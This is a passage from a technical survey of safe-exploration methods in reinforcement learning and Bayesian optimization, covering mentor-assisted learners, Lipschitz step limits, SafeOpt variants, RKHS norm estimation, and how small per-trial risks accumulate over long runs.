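With *n* = 10, and ignoring constants, the learner would need 10⁴⁴ steps before it asked for help on only 1% of them. It has to ask about every region of the space it might enter, and the number of regions multiplies with each added dimension.

Traps don't seem to be the cause. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable has exactly the same exponent. They expect that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. But for a camera image with thousands of pixels, the theorem gives no practical assurance unless a much shorter description captures what matters for safety.

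### Whether the mentor can carry the load

All these results rely on the mentor, rather than the learner, to know what is dangerous, and critics can question whether any mentor knows enough. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's record, so if the mentor will almost certainly cause a catastrophe at some point, a learner that does the same has almost no regret. They answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This rule is reasonable, but it excludes any task whose dangers nobody understands yet.

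The mentor also has to be competent in unfamiliar situations, because those are when the learner asks for help. In the theorems, the mentor has an answer for every state, and Kosoy's adviser is safe in all of them. But a safety driver who has never driven on ice may confidently give a wrong answer, and the learner will then apply it to every similar road.

Cohen and Hutter see a further danger in asking a mentor to watch and veto. A person may not recognize that a long, strange sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never take those actions by accident. Cohen and Hutter therefore have the mentor choose actions, and rely on the agent's pessimism to keep it from trying anything too new. Cohen and colleagues accept that a veto is better when the mentor can reliably spot risky actions, because it interferes less with a successful agent.

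The learner must also notice when it needs help. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner can measure distances between states perfectly. In practice, it would need a program that detects unfamiliar inputs, and building a reliable one is still a major open problem. If the program classifies a new situation as familiar, the learner acts without asking.

Help also has to arrive before the learner acts. This may be realistic for a surgical robot with a surgeon standing by, but Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. One way to reduce the need for supervision is to make the learner's surroundings safer. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to keep a child's world nearly ergodic, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

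Liaw and Plaut's own solution is to have the learner do nothing when it is unsure. Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius that grows with the planned length of the run. Outside the region it always abstains. Inside, it acts unless its data already show that acting does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero without any mentor, though more slowly when unfamiliar inputs are common. The bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method also requires that doing nothing is always safe, which rules out cases such as a car in the fast lane.

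## How far one step may safely go

When a bad trial is final, a learner has to work out beforehand how far it can safely go from a point it has already tested, because it can't find the edge of the safe region by stepping over it. Researchers disagree about how cautious this calculation should be, because short steps can make learning very slow.

### The largest certifiable step

If a measurement is exact, dividing the margin by *L* gives the safe distance. If the true margin may be lower than the measured margin *m* by up to ε, the score at distance *d* is at least *h* + *m* − ε − *Ld*. This stays at or above the threshold *h* as long as

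*d* ≤ (*m* − ε)/*L*.

This is the condition in SafeOpt's reachability operator, solved for distance. No analysis of that one measurement could certify a longer step, because the true margin might be only *m* − ε and the score might fall at the full rate *L*. A longer step would then end below the threshold.

Suppose the margin is 10, *L* is 5, the measurement is exact, and the score falls by 2.5 per unit in the direction the learner explores. The first step is 10/5 = 2. It reduces the margin to 5, so the next step is 1, and the one after that is 0.5. Each step halves the margin, so the learner approaches the threshold, which lies at distance 4, but never crosses it. After ten steps it is at 3.996.

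If each measurement could be off by 1, the steps would be 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 and so on, even if the measurements happened to be exactly right. The learner would never get past distance 3.6, where the margin equals the possible error of 1. It couldn't explore the last 0.4 of safe ground until it could measure more accurately.

The same rule is still used, for example in research on discovering new molecules. In *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026), the safety score is one function applied to the output of another, so *L* is the product of the two functions' constants. Setting each constant twice as high as necessary makes the steps a quarter as long.

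### When *L* is wrong

The table shows what happens in the same example, with exact measurements, when the correct limit for the whole function is 5 but the learner assumes a different value.

| Assumed *L* | First step | Margin after the first step | Steps until the margin is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −2.5 | none possible after a crash |

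Setting *L* twice too high halves the step that any given margin allows, so the learner takes 17 steps instead of 7, all of them safe. An assumed *L* of 2 permits a first step of 5, which lands 2.5 below the threshold. The learner gets no warning, because its only measurement up to then is correct. An assumed *L* of 2.5 is also too low for the function as a whole, but it does no harm here because the slope on this path is exactly 2.5.

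Underestimating *L* is less dangerous if the algorithm doesn't use *L* to certify settings as safe. Losalka and Scarlett ran a version of SafeOpt that certified settings by confidence intervals alone and used *L* only to find expanders. When they reduced *L* by a factor of two to five, every trial was safe, but regret was higher. In that version the kernel determines how far the learner may go, so an error in the kernel could be as dangerous as underestimating an *L* that is used for certification.

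Overestimating *L* can stop the learner as well as slow it down. Suppose the learner can move only in whole units. With *L* = 5, it takes steps of 2 and 1, then stops at distance 3 because the next permitted step is only half a unit. With *L* = 10, it takes one step of 1 and can go no further.

### Measuring before moving

A learner needs more accurate measurements as it approaches the threshold. The error in an average of *n* noisy results shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If one result has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner allows for two standard deviations, ε is 2/√*n*. Keeping ε at half the margin *m* then takes 16/*m*² trials at each point, which is 16 trials at a margin of 1 and 1,600 at a margin of 0.1.

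Losalka and Scarlett describe a function that comes close to the threshold and then stays level. On a fine grid, SafeOpt could test most of the settings on the level stretch. They point out that a simple scheme would have a better guarantee than SafeOpt's theorem gives. The scheme measures every known safe setting until its score is known precisely, expands the safe set, and repeats with the new settings.

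Even this scheme can be slow. Suppose the margin on the level stretch is 0.2, the learner measures it to within 0.05, and *L* is 5. Each step is then (0.2 − 0.05)/5 = 0.03. With the same noise as before, each stop takes 1,600 trials, so crossing one unit of entirely safe ground takes over 50,000 trials.

Extra trials eventually stop helping some algorithms. With the averaging method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, the error never falls below *L* times the averaging distance, so the proof that exploration ends applies only to target accuracies coarser than that. The worst-case exploration length grows in proportion to the number of states and the number of visits each state needs.

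### Gaps and narrow passes

The step rule prevents SafeOpt from crossing a gap of unsafe settings. A setting at distance *d* from an unsafe one has a margin of less than *Ld*, so the largest certified step from there is shorter than *d*, no matter how many trials the learner runs.

With two or more adjustable settings, there may be a safe route around the unsafe region. Whether the learner can follow it depends on the smallest margin along the best route. If that margin is 0.5, the learner has to measure scores to within less than 0.5, which takes more than 16 trials per point with the noise assumed above. If every route crosses unsafe settings, more precise measurements aren't enough, and the learner needs a second safe starting point on the far side, a controller that can interrupt a trial, as in GoSafe, or some other knowledge of the function's shape.

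### The number of points needed to cover a region

A tested point can vouch only for the points within one step of it. If the step is *r*, covering a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least

1/(*V*_d · *r*^*d*)

points, where *V*_d is the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball with radius 1. This volume is 3.14 for *d* = 2 and 2.55 for *d* = 10. With a step of 0.1, the learner needs at least 32 points in two dimensions and 3.9 billion in ten.

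Halving the step multiplies this minimum by 2^*d*, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Using an *L* that is twice the true value adds only ten steps in the one-dimensional example, but in ten dimensions it can make a full search take about a thousand times as long.

A learner that only has to reach one good setting doesn't have to explore the whole cube. The diagonal of the ten-dimensional unit cube is about 3.2 units long, so 32 steps of 0.1 are enough to go from one corner to the opposite one if the whole route is safe. This is a strong argument for goal-directed methods such as GoOSE.

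### What counts as a step in other methods

In a conservative bandit, the size of a step is the amount of reward that a trial could lose. The learner can take a larger step after playing the default for longer, and the arm it tries need not resemble the default. In SafeOpt, by contrast, once the learner has measured a point precisely, measuring it again does not allow a larger step from there.

A company can also make a step smaller by exposing fewer customers to it. Wu and colleagues mention that internet companies usually test a new design on a small share of their traffic, such as 10%. If the design earns nothing, the company loses a tenth of its revenue while the test lasts. This works for harm that grows with exposure, but it can't reduce the harm from crashing a single drone.

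With a Lyapunov function, the step is the amount by which the certified region grows after the model improves. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume continuity because in a discontinuous system, even a slight change of policy can change the behaviour drastically. If every state lies within a distance τ of a point on their grid, the Lyapunov function *v* must fall at each grid point by more than

(*L*_v · *L*_f · (*L*_π + 1) + *L*_v) · τ,

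where the three constants limit how fast *v*, the system's next state and the policy's action can change.

For the pole whose lean grows by half at each step, with *v*(*x*) = *x*², these constants are 4, 1.5 and 1, so *v* must fall by more than 16τ. With τ = 0.01, the learner can certify leans of up to about 1.91, although the pole is recoverable up to 2. With τ = 0.001 the limit rises to 1.99, but the grid needs ten times as many points. The calculation leaves out leans close to zero, where *v* is too small to fall by the required amount. The grid therefore prevents even a learner that knows the pole's behaviour exactly from certifying every recoverable lean. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also expands a safe set as data rule out possible dynamics, and it guarantees maximum safe exploration up to a chosen tolerance within a bounded time.

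For a learner with a mentor, the step is the distance from the current situation to the nearest one for which the mentor gave the same answer. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues set the maximum distance to *T*^{−2/(2*n*+1)}, where *T* is the number of time steps and *n* is the number of values describing each situation. The maximum has to shrink as the run gets longer because a mistake at distance *r* can raise the risk of catastrophe by as much as *Lr*.

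For a million time steps, the permitted distance is 0.0001 if one number describes the situation and 0.27 if ten do. With *L* = 1, a single mistake in the ten-dimensional case could add 27 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A shorter distance would reduce this risk but require far more questions. If the situations span one unit, the bound on questions asked because of distance is of order 1/*r*^*n*, or 10⁴⁰ for a distance *r* of 0.0001 in *n* = 10 dimensions.

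### Where expansion halts

The step rule applies to one trial, and each trial changes what the learner knows. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, studied where this process ends in environments without randomness. Their "uncertain model" lists, for every action in every state, the next states that the learner can't yet rule out. A "feasible zone" is a set of state-action pairs from which the learner can always stay safe, whichever of the listed states comes next. A more accurate model allows a larger zone, which yields data to improve the model further.

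Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Try everything in that zone, then use the results and *L* to rule out next states for actions outside it.

Suppose a tested action leads to position 3, and the zone contains positions 0 to 5. If *L* is 2, an untested action at distance 1 from the tested one must lead to a position between 1 and 5, so it can be added to the zone. If the learner assumes *L* is 3, the action might lead to position 6, so it cannot be added.

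Exploration reaches equilibrium when the zone and the model stop changing. Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks and that exploration reaches equilibrium after finitely many rounds if the problem has finitely many states and actions. They also proved that the zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some outcome outside it. The learner never gets beyond its first zone without some form of continuity, and even then the final zone may be smaller than the truly safe region.

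In one simulation, the learner controlled an object moving along a line, with whole-numbered positions and speeds. The true value of *L* was 1.73.

| Assumed *L* | Rounds until exploration halted | Share of the largest possible zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

With an overestimate of 10%, the learner needed two extra rounds, but with one of 16% it left almost the entire zone unexplored. The coarse grid probably explains part of this sudden drop, since a permitted step shorter than one square is useless. Starting knowledge mattered just as much. The learner began with an exact model of all states within a distance of 2 from the resting point. When the researchers reduced this distance to 1, the learner explored only 0.44% of the zone.

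On a simulated pendulum, exploration stopped at 52% of the largest possible zone when *L* was 3, and at 9% when *L* was 4. The 52% may not be the true equilibrium, because ruling out every impossible next state exactly is too slow and the researchers used an approximation that can miss some. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high *L* and lowering it until exploration succeeds, but never below the true value. A learner that doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering *L*.

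### Long steps or short ones

One argument for longer steps is that short ones make expansion slow. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious confidence bounds slow SafeOpt down considerably. In a drug trial, slow progress can mean that more patients receive doses too weak to help them. Losalka and Scarlett note that some earlier dose-finding methods raised the dose by only one level at a time and had no theoretical guarantees. Under the step rule, even a one-level increase is too large if the levels are far apart and the margin is small.

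A second argument is that many functions are much smoother than the worst case. A single *L* has to fit the steepest place, so the learner takes needlessly short steps everywhere else. It could measure the local slope instead, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do for language models that learn from people's judgments of their answers. In this work, a step is a change to the model's parameters, and every version that answers prompts during training must keep its average harmlessness above a threshold. The longest permitted step is

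α/(√(*M*α) + 2β),

where α is a lower bound on the margin, β is an upper bound on the slope in the direction of the step, and *M* limits how fast the slope can change.

With a margin of 10, a slope of 2.5 and *M* = 0, the step is 2, the same as with *L* = 5 in the first example. If the slope were 0.5 instead, the step would be 10. With a slope of 2.5 and *M* = 2.5, it is 1. As long as the bounds are correct, no step can use up more than half of the margin. But someone still has to supply *M*, so the method replaces an assumption about slopes with one about how quickly slopes change.

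Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a language model with three billion parameters, adjusting only an added set of eight. The algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and no version fell below the safety threshold. A faster primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions were unsafe. Both methods relied on simulated judges, which gave about 520,000 judgments per update, or roughly 157 million over the run, a number people could hardly supply. Developers can also withdraw a version that gives harmful answers, so the experiment measures how much caution slows improvement when many mistakes can be repaired.

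How long the steps should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the first example, assuming an *L* of 5 instead of 10 saves ten trials. If a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 trials, the longer steps are worth taking only if they add less than a 1% chance of a crash. The worse a crash would be, the smaller the acceptable added chance, and for a catastrophe it is close to zero.

Short steps are therefore better when harm is final and *L* is uncertain, provided the learner can still get somewhere useful. With ten adjustable settings, it may not. In that case, reducing the number of settings or adding a second safe starting point is better than risking a lower *L*.

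## Whether the assumptions can be known before the first trial

A learner needs a value for *L* to work out how long its first step may be, but nobody can measure *L* before the first trial. Most other premises of the safety theorems raise the same problem. If a theorem guarantees with 95% probability that every trial is safe, the remaining 5% covers only unlucky noise, not a wrong kernel or a false bound, because the theorem applies only if the kernel and bound are right. When a failed trial is final, the operator has to know before collecting any data that the premises hold.

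### Why programmers replaced the proven interval

The confidence interval in SafeOpt's 2015 theorem is too wide to use. With an information gain of 5 and a failure probability of 5%, the interval in round 10 extends about 470 standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

Suppose the known safe setting scores 10, the threshold is 4, and a single reading has a standard deviation of 1. Before the learner can certify a new setting, it must raise the lower end of the interval above 4, so the model's standard deviation has to fall below 6/470, or about 0.013. That would take over 6,000 trials at the known safe setting if the interval's half-width stayed at 470 standard deviations, but the formula widens the interval with each round. Even if the information gain stays at 5, the learner needs about 135,000 trials to certify its first new setting, so it certifies none in an experiment with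 20 or 30 trials.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, attribute this to the formula's large numerical constants and add that the tighter 2017 formula can be hard to evaluate. They suggest that this is why programmers use a small fixed factor instead, such as 2 for the drone, 3 for GoSafe and 4 for a later version of GoSafe.

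An interval of two standard deviations limits the risk of each trial separately, not of the whole run, and only if the function was drawn at random from the Gaussian process. A real machine has one fixed response. Even without noise, its true score can differ from the prediction by almost *B* standard deviations, where *B* is the bound on the RKHS norm. If the norm is 10, an interval of two standard deviations may cover only a fifth of the possible error.

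### Testing the factor of 2

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often the shortcut fails. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, by summing basic functions from the kernel's function space with random weights. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each. Then they checked whether the true function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere from −2 to 2.

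On average, the function left the interval in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with this average. The intervals must therefore have held almost always for most functions and failed almost always for many of the others. An operator can't tell beforehand which kind of function a machine has. According to the paper, the readings came from between 0 and 1, only a quarter of the range checked. Some failures may therefore have occurred far from any data, where SafeOpt would be unlikely to certify a setting.

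The researchers also ran SafeOpt, with 20 trials per run. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, calculated *L* from the true function and added 10%. With a factor of 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst of the 100 functions, and in 3.95% of runs on average across all of them. This average is much lower than the rate of interval failures because a wrong interval does harm only if it leads the algorithm to test an unsafe setting. If an unsafe trial destroys a drone, a 3.95% rate would still mean losing about one drone in every 25 runs.

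Users of SafeOpt can reply that such factors have worked on drones, pendulums and legged robots. These users often combine a small factor with a short length scale, the distance over which the model treats settings as similar. A short length scale widens the confidence intervals at settings between the tested ones, which partly makes up for the error. Fiedler and colleagues accept that this produces useful caution, but say it doesn't guarantee safety. An engineer who finds a good factor by trial and error on the real machine has already made the unsafe trials that the algorithm was supposed to prevent.

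### Real-β-SafeOpt and the missing norm

The obvious remedy is to calculate a valid interval that is narrow enough to use. Real-β-SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues' version, bases its formula on results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. The formula uses how much the actual trials revealed, which a computer can calculate directly, instead of the most that any series of trials could have revealed. The factor is then *B* plus an allowance for noise, so it is never smaller than *B*.

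The table compares results on the 100 functions. Final performance is the score of the recommended setting, on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible score.

| Width of the intervals | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
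| Real-β, *B* = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Real-β, *B* = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

When Real-β-SafeOpt was given the correct norm, no run was unsafe, but almost a third never started. With twice the correct norm, two thirds never started. With a norm that was too low, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the chosen failure probability was 1%. The algorithm therefore solves the width problem only if the user knows *B* fairly accurately.

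A function's norm depends on how sharply the function changes over distances that the kernel treats as short. If two settings have a correlation of 0.98, a function with a value of 1 at both can have a norm of about 1, but one that drops from 1 to −1 between them has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − 0.98)) = 10. The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of sin(2π*x*) under three kernels of the same family as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. Another test function in the paper has a norm of 1.5 under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the two smoother ones.

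An engineer may know that a motor warms by at most five degrees per extra ampere, but nobody knows how to turn such a fact into an upper limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that yields such a limit from realistic knowledge. Some use a function's values at finitely many points, which give only lower limits. Another describes the norm as a kind of energy that gives extra weight to rapid oscillations, which helps intuition but doesn't produce a number. Choosing a very high *B* to be safe doesn't work either, because a user without a sense of the scale can't judge what counts as high, and too high a value may keep the learner from ever starting.

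A wrong kernel can also make the intervals invalid. When Fiedler and colleagues set the length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt again made unsafe trials. They report that 12.57% of all runs were unsafe, but also that the worst function had 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The two figures can't both be right, because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average, but either rate is far above the permitted 1%. A length scale one fifth of the true one made the search less successful. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference to performance.

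One method shortens the length scale during the run until the model can represent the true function. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) notes that this method follows a schedule that ignores the data and explores more than necessary. It also can't protect the first trials, when the length scale may still be too long. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that many users of safe optimization fix these values beforehand, but that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

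### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should depend only on assumptions that a practitioner can interpret. Their Lipschitz-only method, LoSBO, needs *L* and a limit *E* on the error of any single reading. After a reading *y* at setting *x*, it certifies every setting *x*′ for which

*y* − *E* − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

This is the step rule for an inexact measurement, with *E* as the largest possible error, so every certified setting is guaranteed to be safe. The Gaussian process only chooses among certified settings, so a wrong kernel or factor can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

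LoSBO made no unsafe trials on the 100 functions, and only 0.018% of its runs never started. Its final performance was 90.9%, better than Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. But the researchers had again calculated *L* from the true function, so the theorem already ruled out unsafe trials. The experiment shows how well LoSBO searches when *L* is right, but not whether anybody can find *L*. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail in unusual cases, though they saw none. A variant that needs no grid worked almost as well, and they also ran it on a test function with ten parameters.

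The limit on the noise, *E*, can also be a problem. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If its standard deviation is 1 and the user sets *E* to 3, about one reading in 740 is too high by more than *E*. LoSBO never withdraws a certificate, so one such reading can be enough to admit an unsafe setting. If *E* is only just high enough, a safe setting near the threshold may give a reading below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. The researchers doubled *E* in their experiments to avoid this.

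The Lipschitz constant *L* has to come from another source, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Physics sometimes gives a firm limit. For example, a heater's power and the tank's size determine how much the water can warm per extra minute of heating. A simulation gives only the *L* of the simulated machine, and the real one may respond more sharply.

Estimating *L* on the real machine takes trials, and those trials must already be safe. The steepest places may also lie just outside the region where the learner can measure. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by *a* at every step. If it starts at distance 1 and runs for 100,000 steps, it ends at 0.00005 with *a* = 0.9999 and at about 22,000 with *a* = 1.0001.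 A learner that has tried only values of *a* up to 0.999 has seen final distances of practically zero, so it would estimate a slope near zero just before the system becomes unstable.

Safe trials can prove that an assumed *L* is too low. If two settings 0.1 apart give readings of 12 and 6, each accurate to within 0.5, *L* must be at least 50. But no finite number of readings can prove that *L* is high enough, because the function may fall more steeply between the tested settings or beyond them. This leaves the learner in much the same position as in the example of the two unmarked doors.

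### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and estimate it during the run. After each trial, their algorithm does the following:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions that agree with all readings so far, apart from noise. Each is a sum of several hundred kernel-shaped bumps. The data determine some of the bumps, and the others have random positions and heights.
2. It calculates the norm of every function, which is easy for sums of this kind.
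3. It discards the highest norms, as many as the chosen confidence level allows, and uses the highest remaining one as *B*. If a neural network trained on similar functions gives a higher estimate, it uses that instead.

With the settings in their experiments, the algorithm can discard a little under 80 of the 1,000 norms. The theorem gives 99% confidence that *B* is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. With another 1% allowed for noise, every trial in the run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 · 0.99 = 89.1%. This permits an unsafe trial in about one run out of nine. A stricter guarantee requires only more computing. Raising the 90% to 99.9% takes about 6,600 random functions.

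In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when the assumed norm was 1 and missed the best setting when it was 25, while the new algorithm found the best setting safely. In another example, a guess five times too high left SafeOpt with no setting it could try.

The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A function often changes most sharply in the unsafe part of its range, so a single norm for the whole range can make the learner needlessly cautious in the safe part. With this addition, Tokmak and colleagues tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials, all safe.

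The guarantee on the estimate holds only if the norm of the real function behaves like another random draw from the same source as the norms of the generated functions. If the generator produces only functions with gentle slopes and the machine's response contains a sudden drop, even 1,000 generated functions give no useful limit. The test on 200 functions could not reveal this problem, because the researchers had built the test functions from random bumps as well. They acknowledge that "we never have access to nature's probability space", but reply that a fixed *B* also restricts which functions are possible, and that their method covers a wide range of functions and uses the data. This is a good reason to prefer their estimate to a guess, but the operator still has to supply an assumption about the unknown function, now as a probability distribution instead of a number.

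Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* describes the existing estimates of the norm and of *L* as either heuristic or valid only on average over random functions, which is weaker than a guarantee for one fixed machine. Its own method avoids the norm by sampling whole functions that fit the data and using the highest and lowest sampled values at each setting as the interval. This also works for functions with sudden jumps, if the sampling model includes them. In one example with 1,000 settings, the basic theorem required 21,338 sampled functions, while a refined version generated 1,877 in all and used the last 674 for the interval. The method tuned a Furuta pendulum in 20 trials without a violation, but the paper leaves the effect of a wrong sampling model to future work.

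Wenzel and colleagues explain that the norm is hard to estimate because the simplest function through a set of points never has a larger norm than the true function, so finite data generally give only a lower limit. Their method uses more and more closely spaced points and estimates where the rising lower limit will level off. One version estimates the norm itself and another estimates an upper limit. For sin(2π*x*) under the middle kernel, these estimates were 21.190 and 21.288, and the true norm was 21.192. Under the roughest kernel, the estimated upper limit was below the true norm by less than 0.002%.

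These estimates are very accurate, but they took up to 513 noise-free readings for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. The method also assumes that every reading is safe. That is reasonable when replacing a slow control program with a faster approximation, for example, because each reading is only a calculation. It doesn't help with the first trial on a machine that can break.

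### What safe data can check

Some assumptions concern things that already happen, so people can check them without taking new risks. A factory that has run a machine at one setting for years has good evidence that the setting is safe, and it can measure the noise there by repeating the same trial. A company's sales records show what its default design earns. But rare harm may be missing from the record, noise may be stronger at other settings, and a setting that was safe last year may no longer be safe because machines wear out. A single safe setting may also be of little use. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that a poorly chosen seed set of safe settings, combined with cautious exploration, can leave the algorithm stuck near its starting point.

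Assumptions about settings or actions that nobody has tried are much harder to check. They include *L*, *B*, the kernel and a shield's list of possible outcomes. Data from safe trials can contradict them but can't confirm them, so they have to rest on physics, simulation or experience with similar machines.

An operator can partly check cost signals and mentors. The operator can compare a cost signal with past accidents, but the signal for a drug may leave out a side effect that appears only after months. The operator can also check a mentor's record, but it covers only situations the mentor has faced.

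| What somebody must know at the start | Main methods that need it | Whether data can check it safely | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | SafeOpt and its successors, SafeMDP | Largely, from past operation, if the machine has not changed | The first trial may be unsafe; a poor choice can leave the learner stuck |
| Lipschitz constant *L* | SafeOpt, LoSBO, CoLSafe-MDP, safe equilibrium exploration | Safe trials can show that it is too low, never that it is high enough | Too low: unsafe trials without warning. Too high: slow or blocked exploration |
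| Norm bound *B* | SafeOpt, StageOpt, Real-β-SafeOpt | Data generally give only a lower limit; estimates of an upper limit need further assumptions | Too low: intervals miss the true function. Too high: the learner may never start |
| Kernel and length scale | Methods that certify safety with a Gaussian process | Data can reveal a poor fit, but perhaps only after an unsafe trial | Too long a length scale: unsafe settings pass. Too short: slow learning |
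| Size of the noise | SafeOpt, LoSBO | Largely, by repeating a safe trial, but rare extremes may be missing | A lucky reading can certify an unsafe setting |
| Safe baseline | Conservative bandits, zero-violation algorithms for constrained MDPs, SOOPER | Largely, from past operation, except for rare harm | The fallback itself does harm, or the learner's budget is too large |
| Model of dangers | Shields | Data can add outcomes and narrow their probabilities, but can't prove an outcome impossible | The shield allows a dangerous action |
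| Observable costs that measure the real harm | Constrained MDPs | Partly, by comparison with past accidents | The learner stays within the cap while doing harm that the cost leaves out |
| Competent mentor | Mentee, delegative learning, algorithms that ask for help | Partly, from the mentor's record in familiar situations | The learner copies the mistake and may repeat it in similar situations |

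## How small risks add up over many trials

Most of the guarantees in this field allow some chance of failure even when all their assumptions hold. When the harm is repairable, this means occasional losses that the learner can recover from, but when the harm is final, the learner has to get through every trial without a failure.

Suppose each trial has a probability *p* of destroying the machine. The chance of surviving *n* trials is

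(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a risk of 0.1% per trial, the machine has a 90% chance of surviving 100 trials, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. For a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 trials, the risk per trial must be about one in 20,000.

A learner that becomes safer with experience may avoid eventual destruction, but only if its risk falls fast enough. Suppose the risk on trial *t* is 0.01/*t*. The average risk per trial goes to zero, yet the chance of destruction reaches 13% after a million trials and keeps rising towards certainty. If the risk is 0.01/*t*² instead, the chance of destruction never exceeds 1.7%. Plaut and colleagues observe that an earlier bandit result makes the average chance of catastrophe go to zero, but not the total chance.

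### One trial, one episode or the whole run

A stated failure probability of 5% can refer to a single trial, an episode of many steps, or everything the learner ever does.

| Method | What the stated limit covers | What happens over a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on expected cost | The average cost of an episode | The permitted harm adds up |
| OptPess-LP, S-OPS, SOOPER | With probability 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode | The chance of exceeding the cap stays at δ, but harm within the cap adds up |
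| Conservative UCB | With probability 1 − δ, the running total in every round | The chance of failure stays at δ |
| SafeOpt, SafeMDP | With probability 1 − δ, every trial | The chance of failure stays at δ |
| SafeOpt with a fixed factor of 2 | Each trial separately | The risk adds up |
| Jansen and colleagues' shield | Each action, compared with the safest one | The risk adds up |
| Alshiekh and colleagues' shield | Every action, with certainty | No risk if the model is right |
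| Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm | The whole run, compared with the mentor | The added risk shrinks, but the mentor's own risk adds up |

SafeOpt's risk doesn't grow with the number of trials because its theorem depends on a single event. As Fiedler and colleagues explain, that event is the confidence intervals containing the true function at all settings and in all rounds. If they do, every trial is safe, whether the run has 30 trials or 30,000. The risk does add up over separate runs. If an engineer tunes 100 drones and each run has an independent 5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 99.4%.

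*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once in an episode is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps in that episode. A learner that keeps the expected number below 0.01 therefore has less than a 1% chance of an unsafe episode. This limit can be stricter than necessary. If a robot that drives into lava stays there for 50 steps, it must keep its chance of driving in below 0.02% to meet the same limit.

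This argument holds only if the learner counts late failures in full, but many algorithms discount them. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a designer can represent a violation as an absorbing failure state, which the agent never leaves, with a heavy penalty. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of entering such a state at each step, and entry costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted cost is only 0.09, so the policy would satisfy a cap of 0.1 even though the robot is certain to fail eventually.

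### Dividing a risk budget

A designer who wants a limit for the whole run can divide it among the trials. The union bound states that the probability of at least one failure is no higher than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(any failure) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_n.

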